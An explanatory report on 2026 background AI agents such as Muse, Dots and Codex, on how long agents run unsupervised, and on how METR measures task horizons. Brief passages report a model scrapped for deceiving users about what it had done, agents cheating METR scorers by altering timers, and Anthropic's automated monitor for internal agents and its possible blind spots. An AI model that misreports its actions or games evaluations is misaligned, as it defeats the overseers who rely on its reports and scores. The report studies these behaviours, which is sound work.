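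Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer in Meta's cloud), which also stores the user's data. A separate agent, Sentinel, runs on the same machine and must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. SiliconANGLE reports that Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorises whatever is about to leave the machine, and asks the user where necessary.

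Suppose Muse tries to send party invitations. If the user has only let it read email, Sentinel should block the message or ask the user. If the user has let it send email, the invitations may go out with the wrong date, because a policy can control whether Muse sends them but can't check that the details are right. Meta adds some protection by having Muse check with the user before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. Muse can use passwords and cards without seeing them, and for some purchases the payment service Link generates a card number that works only once.

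Muse is free for most uses. SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* notes that Meta restricts it to adults in the United States.

OpenAI launched Dots three weeks later, on 29 September. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe them as "always-on agents in ChatGPT" that make progress between conversations. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and decides what it may do without asking. Each dot has its own cloud computer and runs on the model GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (Shivam, 2026) reports that dots can also handle recurring work and pass parts of a job to other agents. In one OpenAI demonstration, a dot checked a calendar, found that its user would be working through dinner, and suggested meals to order, with prices.

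When a dot finishes its assigned work, it can go on to do what OpenAI calls "proactive research", according to Playtech.ro's *OpenAI lansează Dots, agenții AI care pot lucra singuri în cloud* (2026). During this research, it can read the user's connected apps but not change anything in them, so it could find an unanswered email but not reply to it.

OpenAI first released Dots to adults on its paid Pro and Business Premium plans, with a test version for large organisations. At launch it excluded Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Pro starts at $100 a month, so Dots cost far more than Muse. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that Meta plans instead to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions.

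On 28 October OpenAI began letting Pro users in the United States text their dot, which can also text them first. The dot has the same memory over text as in the ChatGPT app. OpenAI had promised to publish usage terms after a free first month, but its release notes up to 30 October contain none for Dots. The product was apparently still on sale in mid-November, when OpenAI's *ChatGPT* help index listed guides to setting up a dot. Anthropic's Claude Duet entered testing in October. Meta's launch page and OpenAI's release notes include no user numbers for Muse or Dots, so it is hard to tell how far either has spread beyond early adopters.

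### How the products compare

In the table, "not stated" means that the maker's launch notice doesn't cover the point.

| Product | What starts a run | Where it runs | What it keeps between tasks | What needs approval | Time limit | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | A message, a timer, or a wake-up it scheduled itself | User's computer or OpenAI's cloud | Preferences, corrections and hard-won information, if memory is on | Depends on settings | Unclear; one published run lasted about 25 hours | ChatGPT users, with limits that vary by plan |
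| Gemini Spark | A request, a schedule or a condition the user sets | Google's cloud | Standing instructions and saved browser data | Spending money and sending email | Unclear | Ultra and Pro subscribers in selected countries |
| Amazon Quick | A schedule or a monitored change | Amazon's cloud | Not stated for the agent; users can search seven days of their feed | Not stated | 8 or 18 agent hours a month, depending on plan | Quick subscribers |
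| Muse | A message or a change in something it is following | A virtual machine for each user in Meta's cloud | Facts about the user, which the user can tell it to forget | Sensitive actions, such as emails and purchases | Not stated | Adults in the United States |
| Dots | A message, recurring work or a continuing goal | A cloud computer for each dot | Memory and connected apps | Depends on the user's rules | Not stated | Adults on Pro and Business Premium, with regional exclusions; Enterprise in beta |
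| Snowflake Cortex Agents | A request from a program | Snowflake's service | The conversation thread | Not stated | 6 hours a run | Customers on AWS and Microsoft Azure |

The limits that companies do publish are hard to compare. Snowflake's six hours apply to a single run, whereas Amazon's allowance covers a whole month. If an agent hour means an hour of running, the larger Quick plan would cover three runs as long as Snowflake's maximum:

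18 hours a month ÷ 6 hours a run = 3 runs a month

Spread over 30 days, it comes to 36 minutes a day, and the smaller plan comes to 16.

Meta and OpenAI promise that Muse and Dots will keep working after the user leaves, but neither company specifies for how long in its launch notice. OpenAI's description would fit both a dot that checks one inbox each morning and one that works on a spreadsheet all night.

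### A change to review or an email already sent

Coding agents usually work on a copy of the project. If Codex fixes a bug incorrectly, the faulty fix stays in a proposed change until someone reads it, and rejecting the change leaves the original code unchanged. The reviewer can also run the tests again. Letting a coding agent work overnight is therefore fairly safe, provided someone reviews the result and the agent has no access to live systems.

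Personal agents work in live accounts, where mistakes can be hard to undo. An email cannot be unsent once a client has read it, and a cancelled flight may cost more to rebook. *AI Agents' Next Form Factor* makes a related comparison between scheduled and event-driven work. Someone can correct an error in a weekly report before the next one is due, but an agent that answers emails as they arrive may leave no time to correct a mistake before it takes effect.

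Approval requests restore some of the review that people give a coding agent's proposed changes. Playtech.ro describes an example from OpenAI's own use of Dots, in which a dot noticed on its own that an invoice had never been sent. It prepared the invoice and left the final approval to the person responsible, who saw it before it reached the customer.

Deciding which actions need such a check is difficult. Everyone invited to a meeting will see the change if an agent moves it in a shared calendar, even though the move is neither an email nor a purchase. An agent that asks about every such step leaves its user with much of the work, but if the user grants standing permission, nobody checks the individual actions.

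Coding agents and personal agents are also becoming harder to tell apart. The April update let Codex operate other programs on the user's computer. OpenAI's workspace agents, which teams can schedule or use to answer requests in Slack, are also built on Codex, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT*. Because a "coding agent" may now act on more than code, its permissions are a better guide than its label to how much damage it could do.

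Personal agents also need the cooperation of businesses that never agreed to deal with them. Shivam reports in *Chatbots to always-on AI* that Amazon blocked Muse from its marketplace. Amazon called Muse an unauthorised agent and objected to how it identified itself and handled customers' credentials. Meta disputed the security concerns, saying that Muse cannot see passwords or payment details. That doesn't settle whether a shop has to admit an agent because a customer sent it. Both companies also have money at stake, since Meta plans to earn a share of what Muse buys. A coding agent rarely has this problem, because its user normally has the right to change the project it works on.

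### What testers found

*AI Agents' Next Form Factor* recounts how Jay Peters tested Spark for The Verge soon after its release. He asked it to find his family's grocery spending in a budget spreadsheet, calculate the monthly average and draft an email about it to his wife. Peters wrote "Wow, that's actually nuts" after Spark found the figures and her address and used the couple's private sign-off.

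He then asked Spark to plan a block party. It referred to a shared sign-up sheet that didn't exist and made an ugly slide presentation about city permits. The grocery task had a correct answer in a file Spark could read, but the party required it to work out what was needed and what already existed. If Spark had been free to email the neighbours, they might have looked for the sheet.

Peters was "constantly watching it" or checking its notifications, which cancels much of the benefit of a background agent. He judged Spark "impressive, but it's not worth the cost just yet." Spark required the Ultra plan then, but it is now available on the Pro plan, which lowers the entry price by 80% and weakens his complaint about cost. The lower price doesn't address his complaint about reliability, though Google may have improved Spark since his test.

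Casey Newton of the technology newsletter Platformer had a better experience with Dots. According to Newsroom America, a dot called Kicker turned down a radio interview that clashed with Newton's schedule, answered a bookkeeper's questions and drafted an email to a lawyer about a new holiday policy. It also helped complete a form for an insurance broker by finding the lease, searching city websites and checking budget documents. Newton, who had tried another work agent called Town earlier in the year, was most impressed with Dots and called it highly capable.

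The insurance form is the most informative of these tasks because the answers were in several places and the dot had to work out where to look. But Newton had done only limited testing. His account covers a handful of office jobs and doesn't show whether Kicker would still have the right lease or accurate information about his schedule after months of use.

The day before Dots launched, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. That gives users a reason to check an agent's reports as well as its work. Users who are away while an agent works can't see whether it sent an email, so they have to rely on its report or look in the outbox. Altman and other executives stressed that Dots use GPT-6 Astra, which is much better aligned by OpenAI's own assessment.

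Shivam reports that Meta has tested a human concierge service in which contractors take over some phone calls that Muse cannot complete, such as calls to book appointments or check whether products are in stock. This can make Muse's successes harder to interpret. A user who asks for a haircut on Friday and gets one has received a useful service, but the booking may be weak evidence of what the agent can do alone.

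## How long do agents run in everyday use?

The best public data on how long agents run come from coding tools. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a typical turn lasts about 45 seconds, and only about one in a thousand lasts longer than 45 minutes. Those figures leave out agents that start on a timer or work with no user present, and there is much less evidence about how long those agents run.

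### Turn length in Claude Code

The figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (18 February 2026), which analyses millions of interactions from Claude Code and Anthropic's public API, the service through which other companies' software calls Claude. The API data cover thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same job, so it could study only single actions there. It can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, so all the run-time figures describe that one product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming.

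Anthropic timed each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. If Claude works for three minutes, asks which database to use, gets an answer an hour later and works for six more minutes, that counts as a three-minute turn and a six-minute turn.

The median turn lasted between 40 and 55 seconds throughout the months Anthropic examined, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell to about 42 minutes. Anthropic suspects that new users contributed to the decline, since the number of people using Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February. People returning from the holidays may also have moved from hobby projects to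 narrower work tasks.

The same growth makes the flat median hard to interpret. If existing users gradually gave Claude longer jobs while new users kept arriving with short ones, the median could stay at 45 seconds.

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), counted Claude's actions within each turn in about 400,000 interactive sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. On average, each prompt led to around 10 actions, such as reading a file or running a command. The average was above 100 actions per prompt in about 2% of sessions and above 500 in one session in 2,300.

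People made about 70% of the planning decisions in these sessions, such as what to build and what counts as done, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Claude also did more per prompt for people who knew the subject, taking about 12 actions in sessions that a classifier rated as expert and about five in novice sessions. The gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work of similar value. Claude has less reason to stop and ask when, for example, an accountant can state exactly which rules a script must enforce.

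### A few long turns take up much of the time

The median turn is short, but much longer ones may take up most of an agent's working time. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines Claude Code usage records from client companies with their GitHub activity. In its data from spring 2026, the median turn lasted one minute, the 95th percentile was 8 minutes, the 99th was 27 and the 99.9th was 94.

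In a thousand such turns, the shortest 500 take at most 500 minutes altogether. The longest 50 take at least this much:

(40 × 8) + (9 × 27) + (1 × 94) = 657 minutes

The longest 5% of turns take up more total time than the shortest half. Although a random turn is probably a quick exchange, a random minute of agent activity has a good chance of being part of a long job.

Agents may spend much of that time waiting. Jellyfish measures elapsed time, including gaps when Claude Code was inactive. In a small sample of the longest turns, one agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests to finish, and another ran a check every 10 minutes that produced nothing. Work on login and access systems had the least idle time.

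The 94 minutes are about double Anthropic's figure, but turns may not have doubled in length, because the two studies differ. Jellyfish studied its own clients, used later data and defined turns differently, ending each one at the next human input.

Jellyfish also reports that long-running agents are more productive, with the longest turns leading to about 20 times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) as turns in the bottom 90%. But the longest turns also lasted at least 94 times as long as the median turn, so they were more productive per prompt but probably not per hour. Output per prompt may matter more to users who do something else while the agent works.

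### Why experienced users approve more and interrupt more

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users with around 10 sessions.

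Both rates can rise because experienced users move from checking each action in advance to watching for mistakes and interrupting. Suppose Claude is about to edit the wrong file. A new user who approves each step sees the request and refuses it, so there is nothing to interrupt. An experienced user has already let Claude go ahead, notices the wrong file name a minute later and stops the run.

Anthropic reasonably reads the pattern as a sign of active monitoring, but there are other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, and may have differed from other users from the start. Anthropic plots approval and interruption separately against experience, so the curves don't show whether the people who approve everything are the ones who interrupt.

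Users also interrupt Claude for reasons other than to correct it. When Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, it found that in 32% the user was trying to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone.

Claude also ends many turns itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops), while 12% of its stops were to request missing passwords or other access. A short turn doesn't necessarily mean that the user distrusts the agent, because an agent that lacks a password may stop after two minutes however much freedom it has been given.

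People are mostly inactive during long jobs. In the Jellyfish data, 83% of the longest turns had low supervision, meaning that a person was active for at most 30% of the time, compared with 9% of turns in the bottom 90% by length. Part of this gap follows from the definition, since a user would have to be active for more than 28 minutes of a 94-minute turn to exceed the threshold. Usage records also don't show whether someone is watching the screen without typing.

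In the API data, some human involvement was visible in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of actions on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This may be because approving every step of a complex task would take a person a very long time.

### Do users hold their agents back?

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people let them exercise, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Its main evidence is that the length of the longest turns rose smoothly. Anthropic argues that it would have jumped with each new release if it depended only on what models could do. The smooth rise suggests that people were gradually learning to trust the tool.

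A smooth curve is weak evidence for this. Anthropic plotted a seven-day average over all interactive use, which mixes people who switch to a new model at once with people who switch weeks later, so even a sudden improvement in the model could look gradual. The Latent Space newsletter *Anthropic's Agent Autonomy study* also describes the later part of the chart as less smooth, with a dip when the user base doubled and a rebound when Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

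Jellyfish separated its data by model and found that the longest turns with Opus 4.7 rose above 150 minutes while people were first trying it, then settled near 90 minutes by late April. The longest turns with Opus 4.6 had stayed between roughly 70 and 100 minutes. Jellyfish presents this as a new model extending how long agents can run, but the lasting difference appears small. The spike could have come from enthusiasts testing the new model on their most ambitious projects.

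The tasks people gave Claude Code also changed between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on data analysis and writing roughly doubled to about 20%. Anthropic also estimates, by comparison with freelance job ads, that the average session's value rose by 27%. A user who moves from repairing a button to building a payment page will probably see longer turns, even if they trust Claude no more than before.

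Anthropic was improving the product daily, and some of those improvements shorten turns. For example, it introduced a mode for Opus 4.6 that generates text 2.5 times as fast. A 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating text would take 18 minutes in that mode, even though the agent would do the same work just as autonomously.

Anthropic's second piece of evidence comes from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled. But the models improved over the same months, so staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct. That would mean autonomy kept pace with ability, whereas an overhang would mean it lagged behind. The success rates also depend on Claude's own classification of the sessions.

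Anthropic also mentions METR's estimate that Opus 4.5 has a task horizon of nearly five hours at a 50% success rate, but warns that this isn't directly comparable with a 42-minute turn. Nobody can infer an overhang from the two figures without knowing how long the agent itself would take on tasks of that length. The bug fixer described earlier did eight hours' worth of human work in 40 minutes, so an agent like that could be working at the limit of its ability and still produce only 40-minute turns.

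Better evidence would come from an experiment that gave some users' agents more freedom than others', with the same model and similar tasks. Without one, there are individual cases that point in both directions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes nine agents that Anthropic left to work on an AI safety research problem in April 2026. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared findings for a combined 800 hours, an average of 89 each, and closed 97% of a measured performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. This is far beyond what the one-in-a-thousand turn in Claude Code involves, though the agents had a clear score to improve and about $18,000 worth of computing.

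OpenAI's experience with its own researchers suggests less room for agents to run longer unsupervised. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that, by OpenAI's account, people still had to step in more than half the time on jobs that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents could plausibly work alone for longer than they do now when tests can check their work, but Anthropic's usage data can't establish how much longer.

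### What the interactive figures leave out

Anthropic's turn lengths cover interactive sessions, in which a user and Claude take turns. They don't cover work that runs without a user, such as a nightly dependency check. Claude Code's routines arrived in April 2026, after the autonomy study. Developers could already run Claude Code from a script, in what Anthropic calls headless mode, but Anthropic's later study of 400,000 sessions excludes those runs. It also excludes use through other companies' code editors and through software development kits.

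Anthropic calls the non-interactive use it excluded "a substantial share of activity" and says measuring it is a priority, but gives no figure. The study therefore can't be used to estimate how much Claude Code runs in the background. If unattended use is growing faster than interactive use, the typical turn could stay at 45 seconds while agents spend more of their time working alone.

Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool. Anthropic counts the hours in which the agent was running, not the hours people spent typing. At 45 seconds a turn, it would take 1,600 turns a week to fill 20 hours. Longer turns, several sessions at once or unattended runs could each help explain the total.

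Anthropic also found that the most autonomous groups of actions in its API data included checking whether systems were healthy during regular "heartbeat" wake-ups, watching email for urgent messages and sending meeting reminders. These sound much like the work of scheduled agents. Claude rated their autonomy between 7.5 and 8 out of 10 and their risk below 2.

Overall, 73% of API actions appeared to involve a human in some way. Anthropic considers this an upper bound because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. So roughly a quarter of actions or more had no visible human involvement. This is Anthropic's closest measure of unattended use, but it counts actions rather than agents, so one very active agent can count for more than hundreds of less active ones. A person may also review the work later without Anthropic seeing it.

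Public code doesn't show how long agents run either. Anthropic cites a study of 128,000 public software projects that found signs of coding agents in an estimated 16–23% of them by the end of October 2025. A follow-up found rates more than twice as high among projects created later. The researchers looked for traces such as a tag naming an agent as co-author. Such a tag can show that an agent contributed, but not how long it worked or whether anyone was watching.

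### Several agents at once

The published figures for OpenAI's Codex cover how many tasks people run at once. By early June 2026, about half of users ran multiple tasks simultaneously on a given day, up from under a third in mid-April, according to Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets* (2026). *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex usage written by OpenAI staff and academic co-authors, found that the number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of the year. More than 10% of users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week.

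Someone with three agents running can't follow all of them closely, so at least some of this work happens in the background. Even so, Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that a growing number of heavy users feel "mentally fried" from supervising several fast-moving agents.

Codex users are also handing over larger jobs. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) describes a sample in which 25.6% of individual users had made at least one request that a model estimated would take an experienced person more than eight hours. Johnston and colleagues report that this share has grown nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. The sample was 0.1% of individual users who had let OpenAI train on their queries. The figures don't show how long Codex ran or whether it succeeded. The Next Web adds that OpenAI both sells Codex and measures its use.

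Inside AI companies, the totals are much larger. The heaviest Codex users at OpenAI generate more than 60 hours of agent work a day, according to the news site NeuronFeed. That requires an average of at least two and a half agents running around the clock, or more agents running for shorter periods. Across OpenAI's research organisation, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026. Those 25 or so hours could come from one agent working day and night or from 25 agents working for an hour each.

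Anthropic released a similar figure in September. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. How long each one ran is a separate matter, because the number running at once depends on both how often agents start and how long they last:

agents running at once = agents started per hour × average run time in hours

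To keep 30,000 agents running, Anthropic would have to start 40,000 an hour if the average run took 45 minutes, or 1,250 an hour if it took a full day. Either way, people can't approve the agents' actions one by one.

Software does most of the checking instead. An automated monitor screens every action before it takes effect, usually within seconds. In August, Anthropic's monitoring covered more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A separate system examines what agents have already done and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People see about 50 of the most serious cases. The low block rate could mean the agents seldom try anything harmful, or that the monitor misses some harmful actions. To tell which, Anthropic would need to test the monitor on harmful actions it had planted.

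## What does a task horizon measure, and how fast is it growing?

Unlike run times, which come from records of agents at work, task horizons come from tests. On METR's software tasks, the 50% horizon grew from about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. It doubled every three to seven months, depending on the years and tasks included. Estimates for later models are far less certain because METR had few tasks hard enough to test them.

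### From human times to a success curve

METR starts by finding out how long each task takes a person. It contracts professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can.

About four people typically attempt each task, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical re-analysis of METR's data. METR leaves out the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If one programmer fixes a bug in an hour and another needs four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task:

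√(1 × 4) = 2 hours

A third programmer who gave up after a whole day would not affect the result. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that METR acknowledges that leaving out such attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Tasks can also look longer than they are, because the people METR hires have never seen the project before and probably need more time than someone who works on it every day. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable timings and relies on an expert's estimate instead.

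Next, METR chooses a harness for the model using a small separate set of tasks, then has the agent attempt each task in the main set six times, starting afresh each time. An automatic scorer marks each run as a success or a failure. METR also looks for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task. Software flags suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR settles the scores.

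Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

- t is the time a person needs for the task, in minutes.
- p is the predicted probability that the model succeeds at a task of that length, so p / (1 − p) is the odds of success.
- α sets the general level of the curve. A higher α means more success at every length.
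- β is the slope. Each time the task length doubles, log₂(t) rises by 1 and the logarithm of the odds falls by β.

METR estimates α and β separately for each model. Some tasks are variants of one another, so METR gives each task in a large family less weight. Otherwise, twenty versions of one puzzle could largely determine the result.

The 50% horizon is the value of t at which the odds are even. The logarithm of even odds is zero, so log₂(t) = α / β at that point. For the 80% horizon, the odds are four to one.

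### The curve for Claude Opus 4.5

On METR's original set of tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two points are enough to recover the slope. Going from 27 to 289 minutes takes log₂(289 / 27) = 3.42 doublings, and over that distance the logarithm of the odds falls from ln(4) = 1.39 to zero:

β = 1.39 / 3.42 ≈ 0.41

With a slope of 0.41, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. An eight-hour task is 480 minutes, or 0.73 doublings beyond the 50% horizon, which gives a logarithm of the odds of −0.30 and a 43% chance of success. The same calculation works for other lengths:

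| Time a person needs | Predicted success of Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 289 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 24 hours | 28% |

An agent's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of almost five hours still fails about one in eleven tasks that take a person five minutes, and it succeeds at more than a quarter of tasks that take 24 hours of work. The horizon is one point on this curve, so it isn't a cutoff between tasks the agent does reliably and tasks it can't do.

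Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and a poor guide to reliability. The curve for Opus 4.5 supports his objection. Extended to a 95% success rate, it gives a horizon of just under two minutes, and at 99%, about seven seconds. The seven-second figure shouldn't be taken literally. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate. If the scorer were broken on 2% of the tasks, even a perfect model could not reach 99%.

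The formula is also only a convenient summary, and its good results don't establish that it describes how models fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and compares it with a different curve, in which success decays exponentially with the time a task takes humans. Both curves ranked the models in much the same order and gave similar horizons. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a re-analysis of METR's individual runs, adds that a horizon curve can't show whether an agent is more likely to go wrong early or late in a task, because that requires repeated runs of the same task.

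### What 50% means for a single task

A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time on average, but its success rate can vary widely between tasks of that length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, it also looked at the model's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

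Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. If each run succeeded independently with the probability METR's curve predicts, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. So when an agent fails a task, running it again is less likely to help than the horizon suggests. Tasks differ in ways that their length doesn't capture, and an agent that lacks a necessary skill will still lack it on the next attempt.

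A model's measured horizon also depends on the harness it runs in. When METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to a widely used system called Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. The estimate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Most of the differences across the five models could be chance, but o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly better under Vivaria.

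### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

METR has changed its tasks over time, so combining horizons from different versions into one series requires care. The original suite, Time Horizon 1 (TH1), dates from March 2025 and has 170 tasks. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), which has 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, usually because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors.

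The table gives 50% horizons in minutes as METR published them in January 2026, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Released | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

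The new estimates mostly fall within the old intervals, but the trend is steeper because GPT-4's horizon went down and the recent models' horizons went up. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 54-fold on TH1 and 91-fold on TH1.1. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

The doubling times differ accordingly:

| Models included | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
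| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using TH1 values for the oldest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 196 days means that the horizon grows about 3.6-fold in a year. At 89 days, it grows about 17-fold:

2^(365 / 89) ≈ 17

Growth was faster in the recent period on both suites, so the new tasks alone don't explain the acceleration. The exact rate is less certain. METR gives a range of 107 to 161 days for the TH1.1 doubling time since 2023, but no range for the period since 2024, which includes fewer models. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January release, estimates a doubling time of about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

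Some errors in the human timings would not change these rates. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for relying on a very small and biased sample of people. If METR's programmers took 50% longer than typical ones on every task, every horizon would be 50% too long, but the doubling time would be the same, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change how fast they grow. An error that grew with task length would change the doubling time. This is a real possibility, because METR measured human completion times for most of the short tasks but estimated them for most of the long ones.

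METR's estimates for 2026 begin with a big jump. In February it put Claude Opus 4.6's task horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 12 hours in early March after correcting a mistake in how it fitted its curves. The January figures in the table also predate this correction. The revised estimate was still more than double the roughly five hours of Opus 4.5, released two and a half months before Opus 4.6. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR and doesn't take the 12 hours literally.

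The bottom of that interval is about the same as METR's central estimate for Opus 4.5. The comparison between the two models is still more reliable than either estimate alone, because the intervals mainly reflect how much the results might change with a different set of tasks, and both models were tested on the same ones. The overlap therefore isn't a reason to doubt that Opus 4.6 is better, though the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

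The 80% horizons are a partial check because they depend more on shorter tasks, and METR has plenty of those. In the discussion under *METR Time Horizons*, one reader noticed that the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 lies on a straight line through those of o3 and GPT-5.2. Another suggested that measurement noise had inflated the recent 50% figures. The author wanted results from more models before calling the recent figures a change in trend, which seems wise. METR has generally found the 50% and 80% trends to be very similar.

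On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

The essay's author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. In the author's view, progress had sped up because AI companies rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. Once that practice uses a large share of a company's computing power, it can grow only as fast as the total supply. The author also thought growth could speed up if AI systems began to accelerate AI research. To find out which is happening, METR needs to measure models that can already complete nearly all of its test tasks.

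### Why long horizons are hard to measure

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs both easy tasks the model can solve and hard ones it can't, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Few of METR's tasks were hard enough for Opus 4.6. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably and ten some of the time, and it never solved the other five. The upper end of its curve therefore depends on the 15 tasks it didn't solve reliably. If two or three of those 15 tasks had been easier or harder, the horizon could have moved by many hours.

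Adding long tasks makes horizon estimates more precise. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with 14 in TH1. For Opus 4.5, this reduced the upper limit of the confidence interval from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

But METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and estimated the rest. Timing people takes more work as tasks get longer. Four attempts at a 40-hour task would require 160 hours of skilled work, and METR would learn little about the task's length if most of the attempts failed. Estimating takes less work, but an error in the estimate makes the horizon wrong too. If a task estimated at 20 hours really takes a person 10, a model that solves it will appear more capable than it is.

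Cheating causes even larger errors. Suppose METR asks an agent to make a program run faster, and the agent alters the timer instead. The automatic scorer may record a success even though the program is no faster. Counting the run as a success overrates the agent, but counting it as a failure may underrate an agent that could have done the work honestly. Leaving the run out can also distort the curve, because agents may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest.

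This choice matters little if an agent cheats in a handful of short tasks, but a great deal if it cheats in many of the few long ones. METR's 26 June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a 50% horizon of anywhere from 11 hours to more than 270 because the model cheated. The lower figure would put the model slightly behind Opus 4.6, and the higher one would mean it could do half of all tasks that take a person almost seven 40-hour weeks.

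The higher figure, 270 hours, is also about nine times as long as the longest task in METR's TH1.1 data, which Nguyen and Fithian put at about 30 hours. The estimate comes from extending the fitted curve past the last data point. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, the curve is almost flat, so a tiny change in its slope moves the 50% point by days or weeks of human work.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less, and that METR must build much longer ones. METR's new suite, TH2, came with an update published on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). TH2 includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work, some of which requires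 judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

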